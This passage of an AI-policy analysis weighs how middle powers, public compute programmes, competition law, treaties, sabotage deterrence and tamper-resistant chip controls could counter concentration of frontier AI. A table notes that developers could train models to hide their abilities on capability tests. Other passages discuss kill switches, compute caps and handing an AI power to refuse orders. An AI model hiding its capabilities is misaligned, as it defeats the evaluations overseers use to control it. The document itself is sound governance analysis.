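| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying out their shares in American laboratories | $65 billion |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
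| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht calls the $80 billion a package of bribes, such as cheaper electricity for industry and payments to people whom the project harms. The hiring budget is also meant to gain knowledge of unpublished methods, which researchers take with them when they leave OpenAI or Anthropic. Leicht describes recruiting them as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He expects this to stop working as laboratories keep more of their work secret from their own staff.

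A private-style company would run the project, and governments would supply most of the money and own most of the shares. Each member would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company, so that officials couldn't slow its researchers. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on American protection. He worries that Washington could offer a member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He therefore wants members to hand over most of their contributions early, in a form they can't take back.

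Half a trillion dollars over four years is $125 billion a year. That is the low end of what Meta alone planned to invest in 2026, and about 18% of the five American companies' spending that year. A group of rich countries could borrow this much, as several did during the pandemic.

The more serious problem is that the leaders would keep growing. Leicht's chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts by about 2030. By Dylan Patel's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about 35 gigawatts at the end of 2028, even if together they took only half of that year's new capacity. Leicht says his own figures could be off by a lot. He bases them on the construction that one American laboratory had scheduled by mid-2026, plus some allowance for growth.

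Suppose the coalition ended up with a sixth of a leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Dwarkesh Patel estimates, the coalition would reach the leader's level after

ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years.

Chinese laboratories do far better than this formula predicts. Some have about a thirtieth of the compute Anthropic is expected to have at the end of 2026, which should put them three years behind, but they are only a few months behind. Distillation may explain part of their success, though, and Leicht's plan is for a world in which American companies have stopped selling the models to distill.

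The coalition would also need American permission to start, since both plans depend on chips that American companies design. Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need if Washington blocked the chips. This would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the coalition. The shield would work better with South Korean memory and Japanese materials, but South Korea and Japan are among the countries Leicht doubts would join.

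Leicht disagrees with the blueprint most about the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues say the effort is worthwhile even if it falls short, because it would leave members with trained researchers, data centres and bargaining power. Leicht thinks a laboratory that stays a few months behind is useless in the situation it is meant for. If the leaders restrict access to their best models, a slightly weaker model gives no protection, and if they don't, buying from them is cheaper.

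His dilemma leaves out a short or partial cut-off like the one in June, when a country with its own slightly older model could have kept its hospitals and ministries running. But open-weight models already provide some of that protection for free, so the case for a half-success depends on how much a government would pay to avoid relying on a Chinese open-weight model.

Leicht writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because cautious finance ministries will not stake their credit on a speculative technology. A later interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, presents him as recommending the project. It gives the same price and describes the same difficulty in asking treasuries for the money.

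### What the leaders cannot make for themselves

Countries that can't afford a frontier laboratory may still have a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few firms or states control and others can't quickly replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory.

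If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC would keep using the ones it has, and its output would suffer only when it needed spare parts or new capacity. If the supply of Korean memory stopped, chip production would stop within months, once stocks ran out. A halt in Taiwan would stop most chip production almost immediately.

These measures would leave existing data centres running, but in a fast-growing industry most of next year's compute does not exist yet. If a leader expected its compute to grow 3.3-fold in a year, the recent global rate, but received no new chips, it would have only about 30% of the compute it had planned. Halting chip supplies to everyone would hold back the followers just as much, so a coalition that wanted to balance against the leader would have to keep supplying the followers.

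Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast frontier AI advances and by how much better the best systems are than cheap alternatives. They find chokepoints useful in almost every combination, and most useful when progress is fast and the gap is wide. The United States would also have the most reason to restrict access in that case.

A country has this kind of leverage only if it is hard to replace. Vietnam, for example, wants to raise its share of the world's chip packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. That would be good for Vietnam's economy, but anyone it refused to serve could still turn to the suppliers of the other 92%.

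The leaders have leverage over the chokepoints too. American export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Micron, an American company, also makes high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The South Korean government would think hard before withholding memory from the country whose troops help deter North Korea.

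### Helping the United States in return for guarantees

In an essay, the research organisation Forethought advises middle powers not to build frontier AI, because catching up with the United States would be too hard. It recommends that they help the United States stay ahead of China and demand guaranteed access to frontier AI in return. It says they should ask for the same commercial terms as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces.

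The essay suggests several ways to make the guarantee hold. Middle powers could host secure data centres for American laboratories, buy large stakes in them, and use so much of their AI that cutting off access would be expensive. The essay says they should also build a relationship with China close enough to make switching sides believable. If the United States refused them access and China offered it, they could send their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The essay acknowledges that this is far outside what governments currently discuss.

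Forethought also worries that the United States might keep its promise only until it had superintelligence and no longer needed allies. One remedy is to give the allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. Another is to demand that the superintelligence refuse any order to attack or coerce other countries. Forethought admits that the second remedy could amount to permanently transferring political and military power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that the AI would refuse such orders, because they would have to be sure that no person or other AI could ever override it.

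In this bargain, the allies align with a leader rather than balancing against it. If the bargain works, allied chips and diplomatic support help the United States win, and more compute comes under American control. In return, the allies receive promises, which are better than nothing. Only the threat to side with China resembles balancing. It would make the middle powers pivotal, as Austria was in 1813.

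An ally's threat to side with China may not be very believable. European and Japanese governments distrust Beijing, and the Netherlands has so far kept ASML's EUV machines out of China at Washington's urging. A government that changed sides would lose American military protection immediately, while the benefits from China would take years to arrive. The threat might still work if American officials thought a second or third cut-off would make an ally angry enough to carry it out.

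Brookings advises against making threats. It argues that using lithography or memory as a weapon would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid, and that mutual dependence already gives both sides reason for restraint. Washington could respond with new licence conditions on chips, tighter rules in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through military alliances. But mutual dependence did not prevent the order in June. In Leicht's account, officials acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and barely considered the effect on allies, so Washington may overlook its dependence on them if they do not raise it.

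So far the countries that control chokepoints have moved closer to the United States. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. Japan and South Korea also signed its San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, along with Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within about a week.

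The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies from theft, illicit transfer and purchase by hostile actors. According to the text quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), this is partly to stop outsiders from gaining "undue economic leverage over the participants". Signing makes it harder for a country to threaten to supply China. In return, the reported terms include working groups on innovation, adoption, supply chains and security, but no guaranteed access to American models. Some members may have negotiated access separately. Any that have not are giving the United States much of the help that Forethought recommends without receiving guaranteed access.

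### A pact to restrain everyone

A proposed treaty would have middle powers prevent any country from developing superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the treaty's drafters, argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The drafters use the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with a superpower and hoping it will respect the ally's sovereignty afterwards, and they think most middle powers would do better to stop the race.

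The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Until then nobody would have to do anything that provoked a superpower, so a government could sign early without taking the risk alone. After that, members would apply a series of measures:

1. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
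2. If a country pursued dangerous research outside the agreed system of verification, they would tighten those controls and then impose targeted sanctions.
3. If it continued, they would move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

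The treaty would set in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose the penalties together. A superpower would therefore know what to expect and couldn't blame the response on one small country. The drafters hope that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the group grew, until one superpower joined to hurt the other, leaving the last holdout alone against the rest of the world.

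The population threshold is harder to reach than the economic one. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a fifth of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. They would need India, which has just signed the San Francisco Declaration, or several countries the size of Indonesia and Brazil.

A critic of the proposal objected online that the United States could approach coalition members one at a time and reward them for leaving early. One of the drafters accepted that the first version did not deal with this. He suggested heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the members' own convictions would protect the coalition more, because a government would be hard to buy off if it expected an American or Chinese superintelligence to end its existence as an independent state, even in the best case.

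A simple calculation shows how much conviction matters. Suppose one country's departure lowers the treaty's chance of success by *d*, the country values success at *V*, leaving would save it costs of *c*, and the United States offers it *b* to go. It stays if

*dV* > *c* + *b*.

Suppose *d* is 2 percentage points. A government certain that superintelligence would destroy it might value prevention at ten years of national income, which would make *dV* a fifth of a year's income, more than any plausible American offer. If it thought the danger only 10% likely, *dV* would fall to 2% of a year's income, and relief from tariffs and a few large data centres might be worth that much. A penalty for leaving would add to the left-hand side, if the remaining members were willing to impose it on a friendly state.

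The critic also thought a superpower that expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept almost any economic pain to get there first. The drafter largely agreed and said this was why the treaty went beyond sanctions. He added that economic measures could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a more serious military deterrent. The plan therefore depends on governments acting early, while sanctions might still be enough, and accepting extreme measures while the danger still looks speculative.

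*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would instead have the United States and China lead the effort as the first members of its executive council, because the effort cannot work without them. This removes the need to coerce the two leaders but requires them to want a halt. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that both have chosen national advantage over cooperation on safety, so the task falls to Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia.

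### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also restrain each other without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that any superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja defend the idea against its critics and say it needs stabilising measures to work well.

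The threats escalate much as the treaty's penalties do. A state would begin with covert sabotage, for example by having an insider damage a training run, and could then move to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres would be the last resort. A leading state that expected this response would have little reason to start a project it could not finish, so it would slow down even though nobody had strengthened the follower.

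*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a weakness in this. Better security and AI-assisted surveillance could make a leading project very hard to hack or infiltrate. Its rivals could then threaten it only with missiles, and every dispute about a training run could become a decision about whether to start a war. The leader has an incentive to remove its rivals' other options by securing its data centres, which it needs to do anyway to prevent theft.

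Deterrence also requires rivals to know how close a project is to success, but watching data centres does not reveal improvements in training methods. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The middle-power treaty is meant to reduce this risk through inspections and agreed thresholds, which are absent when rivals rely on sabotage.

Few middle powers could use such a threat on their own. Britain and France have capable intelligence services and nuclear weapons, but sabotaging an American data centre would mean attacking their main ally. Fear of retaliation would probably deter most others. Sabotage is mainly a way for China and the United States to hold each other back, and middle powers would benefit or suffer as bystanders. Forethought's kill switches are an attempt to give these states a share of the same power by consent.

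### China as a self-declared counterweight

China says it opposes a monopoly on AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could end up limited to a few countries and companies, and he proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization launched a year later with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

China is one of the few actors in AI that have declared opposition to monopoly, but it is also the main contender for the lead. A country in second place benefits whenever others resist the leader, whether or not it objects to monopoly in principle. Other countries therefore cannot infer from China's current statements what it would do if Chinese laboratories moved ahead.

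China also has little compute to share, so its main contribution is open-weight models. These make governments less dependent on American companies but weaken the case for an alternative to both superpowers. Brookings points out that it is hard to justify spending billions on another general-purpose model when a nearly equal Chinese one costs almost nothing. Cheap Chinese models may therefore do more than American pressure to prevent a third source of frontier AI.

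Washington treats the new organisation as a competitor to Pax Silica. In August 2026 Reuters reported on an undated draft letter from the State Department, which said that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan had signed up to both. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings notes that the draft never mentions China, and that its wording is broad enough to cover a joint project between Europe and Japan, for example. If the draft became policy, middle powers might have to choose between American goodwill and joint projects of their own.

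### What middle powers have actually done

Japan has the most developed industrial project. Noetra, a consortium with money from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories, fields where American companies are less dominant. It aims to produce a general model around fiscal year 2028 and one that can operate robots around 2030. Its planned cluster would have about 27,500 Nvidia chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, and all of them would be subject to American export rules. Japan wants its manufacturers to control the data from their factories, and it has not tried to match the leading laboratories.

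South Korea pays domestic companies to compete to build general models. Its science ministry says that Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and that the list gained four more Korean models in the first half of 2026. This is impressive for a country of 52 million people, but the models are weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

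EU member states compete over where the gigafactories will go and whose companies will benefit. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and the EU signed only in late June 2026, after the American order had shown how exposed the EU was. Mistral, the leading European developer, still trains models but increasingly sells computing capacity, using Nvidia's chips and funding from Microsoft.

Canada has been among the most vocal of these states. In a speech at Davos, its prime minister, Mark Carney, warned middle powers about having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies, according to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, saw Carney's visit to Europe in September as a search for a way around American policy. The following month, Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded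 countries to build and govern AI.

Canada also signed a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU asked for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement, led by Norway and Finland, as only a call to action. The signatories included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which signed the American declaration a few weeks later. The Emirates also plan to host a 5-gigawatt campus with the United States, nearly the size of Leicht's entire project, and can therefore profit from housing frontier AI while asking for controls on it.

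Britain did not sign the joint statement, although it had said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Its main asset is the AI Security Institute, whose tests of Mythos other governments wanted to learn from. Testing gives Britain early knowledge of what the leading models can do. Because this depends on American companies giving the institute access, Britain has more to lose than Canada from annoying the US government.

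These choices fit what Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls hedging, one of four approaches it recommends. The others are to specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower or share sovereignty with other countries. Most governments are doing a little of each. This is prudent for each government, but a coalition strong enough to restrain a leader needs members that commit to it.

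Joint training has barely begun. Project Tapestry, an open consortium, has coordinated small training projects across four sites, including one between India and Australia in which each side kept its data at home (AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026)). The project shows that institutions in different countries can train a model together without handing over their data, but not that they could do so at the scale of a frontier model.

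According to Brookings, governments could do more as customers than as investors. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1% of that to AI from coalition members, the suppliers would receive about €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. A company with firm orders can borrow against them, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. The orders would be for systems used in power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls the software than about its price.

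The European Commission has proposed a law that would let public buyers consider more than price when they choose cloud and AI services, but it would not require them to buy differently. An earlier European project, Gaia-X, aimed to create a shared cloud to reduce dependence on American companies. It had hundreds of members and held meetings about standards for years, but it had little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product, and the American companies kept their customers.

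## Public and international bodies that share or cap compute

Governments can also supply AI compute themselves. A public body that sells no AI products loses no business when a trailing developer catches up, so it has fewer reasons than SpaceX or Google to withhold compute. But it can counter concentration only if it has enough compute to make a difference, and governments own very little. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the American think tank CNAS, 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, where companies own most of it.

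### How much compute the public programmes have

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers supercomputer time, data, models and training. *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the original systems had the computing power of about 5,000 H100 chips. xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 AI chips before the end of that year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 350 times NAIRR's original capacity.

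Researchers could use only part of that capacity for AI. CSET puts the share allocated to AI projects at roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. At full speed, OpenAI's chips could perform that many operations in about 40 minutes. Summit, an ageing supercomputer, supplied seven-eighths of the original capacity and was due to close in October 2024. Other systems have joined since, so the current total could be higher or lower.

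The NAIRR pilot would have expired in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure (GovExec, 2026). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The award, which is about what Anthropic spends on compute every eight hours, pays for coordination, a website and user support. A House committee's proposed budget includes another $25 million for the pilot (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025). Senators have also reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law (MeriTalk).

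Even a larger budget would buy less than it used to. Dan Stanzione, who directs the Texas supercomputing centre that helps run NAIRR, complained in The Daily Texan's *NSF awards university nearly half million dollars to contribute to supercomputer project* (2026) that his centre now has to buy the same components as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

NAIRR has also spread its compute across about 900 research teams and educators. Equal shares of the original capacity would have given each the equivalent of five or six H100s. That suits university research, but a balancer would have to give most of its capacity to one follower. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, so NAIRR relies partly on the companies it would have to balance against.

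National Compute, a private company, wants to pool computing capacity from many suppliers for researchers and smaller developers. Its co-founder Anjney Midha says there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which comes close to declaring an aim to counter the concentration of compute. According to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, National Compute planned to give $100 million of computing time to a US government science programme. At ordinary prices, $100 million would rent 7 to 10 megawatts for a year. The company hopes to assemble 2,000 megawatts by 2030, less than half of what Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have at the end of 2026.

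California's CalCompute has no computing capacity yet. A 2025 state law calls for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only once the legislature funds it, according to the text at Counsel Stack. The plan is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no filing in August 2026. A non-profit that has also named itself CalCompute is writing its own report, so news about the two is easy to confuse. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) describes a consortium that is still surveying the computing resources the state already has.

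Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some California colleges are setting up data centres and designing alternatives to ChatGPT, while continuing to work with commercial providers. This could make a college less dependent on OpenAI, but it does not create a competitor to OpenAI's research.

The European gigafactories are the only programme here comparable in scale to a leading laboratory. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents if each chip matched 2.5 H100s, roughly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips do. Anthropic used about that much compute in December 2025.

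| Programme | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI in December 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, as of 2024 | about 5,000 | 0.3% | Becoming permanent |
| CalCompute | none | 0% | Plan due 1 January 2027 |
| British public AI computers | about 5,600 now, 106,000 planned | 0.3% now, 6% planned | Partly built |
| EU gigafactories | about 1.25 million planned | 72% | First sites expected around mid-2028 |

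The British figures convert the totals in *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial tracker, so they are rough.

The leading developers will keep adding compute before 2028. If Anthropic's compute tripled every year, it would have about 15 times as much as all five gigafactories combined by mid-2028. If the gigafactories used newer chips, each worth eight H100s, they would together have more than a fifth of Anthropic's total. A European developer with exclusive use of all five might remain competitive with that much compute, but universities, start-ups and manufacturers will all want time on them.

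### Competition law

Competition authorities can change what the owners of chips are allowed to do, although they have no chips of their own to share. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that chips, cloud computing and AI models are concentrated enough to justify the kind of rules that governments have long applied to railways and telephone networks.

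One such rule is structural separation, which stops a company from owning businesses at two levels of an industry. Under it, Google might have to choose between renting out chips and developing models, much as the Justice Department first wanted Bell to give up its equipment maker. Another is a non-discrimination duty, which would make a cloud company offer every developer the same prices and terms.

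A duty to offer equal terms would protect a follower from a cloud company that favours its own laboratory, but not from a richer customer. A follower that can afford only $20 million a megawatt still could not buy compute priced at $40 million. The duty would also prevent a cloud company from balancing against the leader by charging the follower less, since charging the leader $25 million and the follower $13 million is discrimination. A regulator that wanted a closer race would have to exempt discounts for small developers or reserve some capacity for them.

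Separation also has a drawback, as the US case over Google's search monopoly showed. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and compete. The department dropped the demand in March 2025 because a forced sale might have unintended consequences. Google's investment had given it influence over Anthropic but had also helped Anthropic compete with Google.

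Judge Amit Mehta decided the remedies in September 2025. He banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026. The order may help AI companies that offer search, possibly including OpenAI, but it does not redistribute any compute.

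Merger control could stop a leader from buying the follower, which would keep the follower available as a potential partner for a balancer. It has done little about partnerships so far. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Merger control also would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from reaching half of the world's compute by renting more chips every year, since neither would be buying a competitor.

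Authorities have also examined the cloud companies. In July 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and recommended an investigation that could lead to binding rules. That November the European Commission began investigating whether the same two companies' cloud services should face the EU's stricter rules for digital gatekeepers. Both authorities focused mainly on whether customers could switch providers, and neither decision required the companies to rent out AI chips fairly.

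Competition cases are slow as well. The Google search case took nearly five years to reach Mehta's decision. At its recent pace, AI compute would grow more than 300-fold in that time.

### One laboratory and a global cap

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a public body that would replace the leading laboratories, rather than compete with them as a laboratory built by a coalition of middle powers might. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train the most advanced models, and would do so in a single secure facility with researchers from all its member states.

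*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes two thresholds for training compute. Developers could carry on as usual below the lower one. Between the two, they would have to convince a regulator approved by MAGIC that a model was safe before training it. Only MAGIC could train models above the upper threshold, which Miotti suggests initially setting at 10²⁴ operations.

That cap is now very low. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times as much compute as the cap allows, and GPT-5 used 66 times as much. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach the limit in about three days. The rule would therefore restrict many companies and some universities, as well as the leading AI developers.

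The cap would also have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a given ability drops to a third each year, a developer could train a model as good as GPT-5 within the limit after

ln 66 / ln 3 ≈ 3.8 years,

or about the middle of 2029. Starting from the more efficient Kimi K2.5, it would take only 1.6 years. To keep the same abilities out of reach for three years, MAGIC would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²² operations. Miotti expects it to revise the thresholds as methods improve, but each cut would outlaw work that had been legal the year before.

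MAGIC would also maintain what Miotti calls a kill switch, a system for stopping training runs and withdrawing models in an emergency. Regulators would practise using it, for example by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Member states would get technical expertise, while other states would face export controls on chips and perhaps sanctions.

Under Miotti's plan, one large country would adopt a cap first and then persuade the others. He suggests the United States or Britain. The United States would give up its companies' lead for a share in a common laboratory, MAGIC, much as it would have given up its nuclear lead under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But that plan would have spread nuclear plants among countries, whereas MAGIC would have a single facility, and whoever seized it would have all the frontier AI.

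### Chips that enforce a balance

Another proposal leaves several countries with AI of their own and puts the controls inside their chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call the mechanism a flexHEG. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A small extra processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out.
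2. A sealed case protects both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip.
3. The extra processors in many devices combine their records and sign a statement, for example that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. The statement need not reveal the exact number or anything else about the model.
4. If the states involved agree, the processors can also refuse to run a computation that breaks a set of rules.

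Nobody has yet built a flexHEG that rival governments would trust. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use the term "balance of power guarantees" for arrangements that stop one state from getting too far ahead in AI. This makes them unusual among writers on AI policy, who seldom state balance as an aim. They list seven options, which states could combine:

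| What states would measure | What they would cap or share | Difficulty, according to Aarne and Petrie |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, training data or training operations | A cap on each | Relatively feasible, but better methods would still raise capability |
| Compute in data centres | A cap on the total | Tracking chip sales would be enough, without flexHEGs |
| Scores on tests of ability | A cap on capability | Technically quite difficult, because developers could train models to hide what they can do |
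| Whether others have access to a leading model | Shared use of the model | Difficult for chips to enforce without a trusted go-between |
| Large training runs or new deployments | Each bloc could veto the others' | Simple for all compute, hard for particular runs |
| Frontier work outside a joint project | One shared laboratory | Mainly a political problem |
| Military forces, such as drone fleets | A cap near today's level | Fairly easy to verify, but may not be enough |

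Sharing models would help a follower most directly. The leader could send a model in encrypted form to another state's chips, which would run it without letting anyone copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could not withdraw the model later or see what the other state used it for. A middle power with such a copy would not have lost access when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would still depend on the leader for the next version, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could agree to keep sharing, perhaps at a market price.

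The simplest veto would require each AI chip to have a regularly renewed licence from every bloc. If the United States and China were the two blocs, either could stop much of the other's AI by refusing to renew. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to refuse often, but they think the threat would give a lagging state enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They compare this to a milder form of mutual sabotage, in which states let licences expire instead of firing missiles.

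A veto that covered only new training runs would disrupt ordinary users much less, but the chips would have to identify which runs would produce models more capable than any existing ones. Such rules are hard to write because a chip can measure only the computation, not how people will use the result.

Governments would also have to trust the hardware. Inspectors might take apart one device in every thousand to look for secret changes. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. That may be enough to stop a state from assembling a large secret cluster, but stealing a model could take just one compromised device.

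Older chips, which lack flexHEGs, are another gap. If every new chip had one and world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the older chips would make up only about 9% of the total after two years. But 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could still repeat a training run the size of GPT-5's in about 12 days.

### Why a leader might refuse to sign

Aarne and Petrie test whether two rival states would keep such an agreement. Let keeping it be worth 1 to each state, and let winning the race be worth *W*. An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*. If it does not, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Losing the race is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. Each state keeps the agreement if

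*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 10%, neither state breaks the agreement unless doing so gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. That threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (*W* = 2). Inspections that expose cheating quickly would keep the cheater's chance of winning, *p*, nearer to 50%, because the other side could start racing too.

The two states in this model are equally strong, but real ones may not be. Suppose the leader already has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement, so the leader would refuse to sign. Racing is worth only 0.27 to the follower. Such an agreement is therefore easiest to reach while the race is close. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states poised to pull ahead would give up a great deal by guaranteeing a balance of power. Such states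 might instead promise something narrower, such as not developing anything that would defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents.

### The danger of a central authority

A body that can cap everyone's AI is a concentration of power. MAGIC would set the limit, be exempt from it, run the only laboratory allowed to exceed it and control the emergency switch. A faction that captured MAGIC would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, and no rival could build a comparable system in response. Under Kaplan's fifth rule, states should restrain anyone who wants to set up an authority above them, for much the same reason.

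A veto is less dangerous than a monopoly because it lets a state stop others without giving that state better AI. But a failure in shared controls can create a monopoly. If one state found a flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, it could veto the update that would fix the flaw, leaving only its rivals' chips restricted.

Proposals usually divide control among several key-holders. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a few major states must all sign any change to the rules, and smaller states could share one signature. For the hardware, they suggest that two blocs each supply a security processor and that the device lock if the processors disagree. No single government could then rewrite the rules or hide a back door in the whole system.

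Unanimity makes abuse harder but slows safety rules, since the state most willing to take risks can block them. A supermajority is quicker, but its members could act together against one country. If there are ten votes and a rule needs seven to pass, a state needs four to block it. Aarne and Petrie's formula gives three, which is one too few. They note that some people might welcome a majority's power to overrule the leading state, as a remedy for concentration. The leading state would probably insist on a veto before it joined.

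A narrow mandate would limit what the key-holders can do even when they agree. Aarne and Petrie would put the controls only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices, and would confine the rules to threats to international security. They also suggest a permanent right to run small computations, which they compare to a bill of rights. This right would protect a hospital or a small company much better than a laboratory trying to catch up, because the rules exist to control frontier training. They say it would be technically very challenging to build this right, or rules that limit future rules, into early versions of the controls. Without these built-in limits, the mandate would rest on treaties and national laws, which the same governments could change.

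A sunset clause would end the authority's powers on a fixed date unless its members renewed them. By default, FlexHEG chips would instead lock when their rules expire, after perhaps three months, until the key-holders approve a new set or extend the old one. This prevents users from escaping a cap by ignoring updates, but a deadlock could shut down AI everywhere. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules, or have the chips fall back to small computations only.

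Under a true sunset clause, the chips would become unrestricted when the agreement expired. The authority could not continue without its members' consent, but a state that expected to win an open race would only have to wait for the agreement to expire and refuse to renew it.

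## Whether narrowing the gap makes AI less safe

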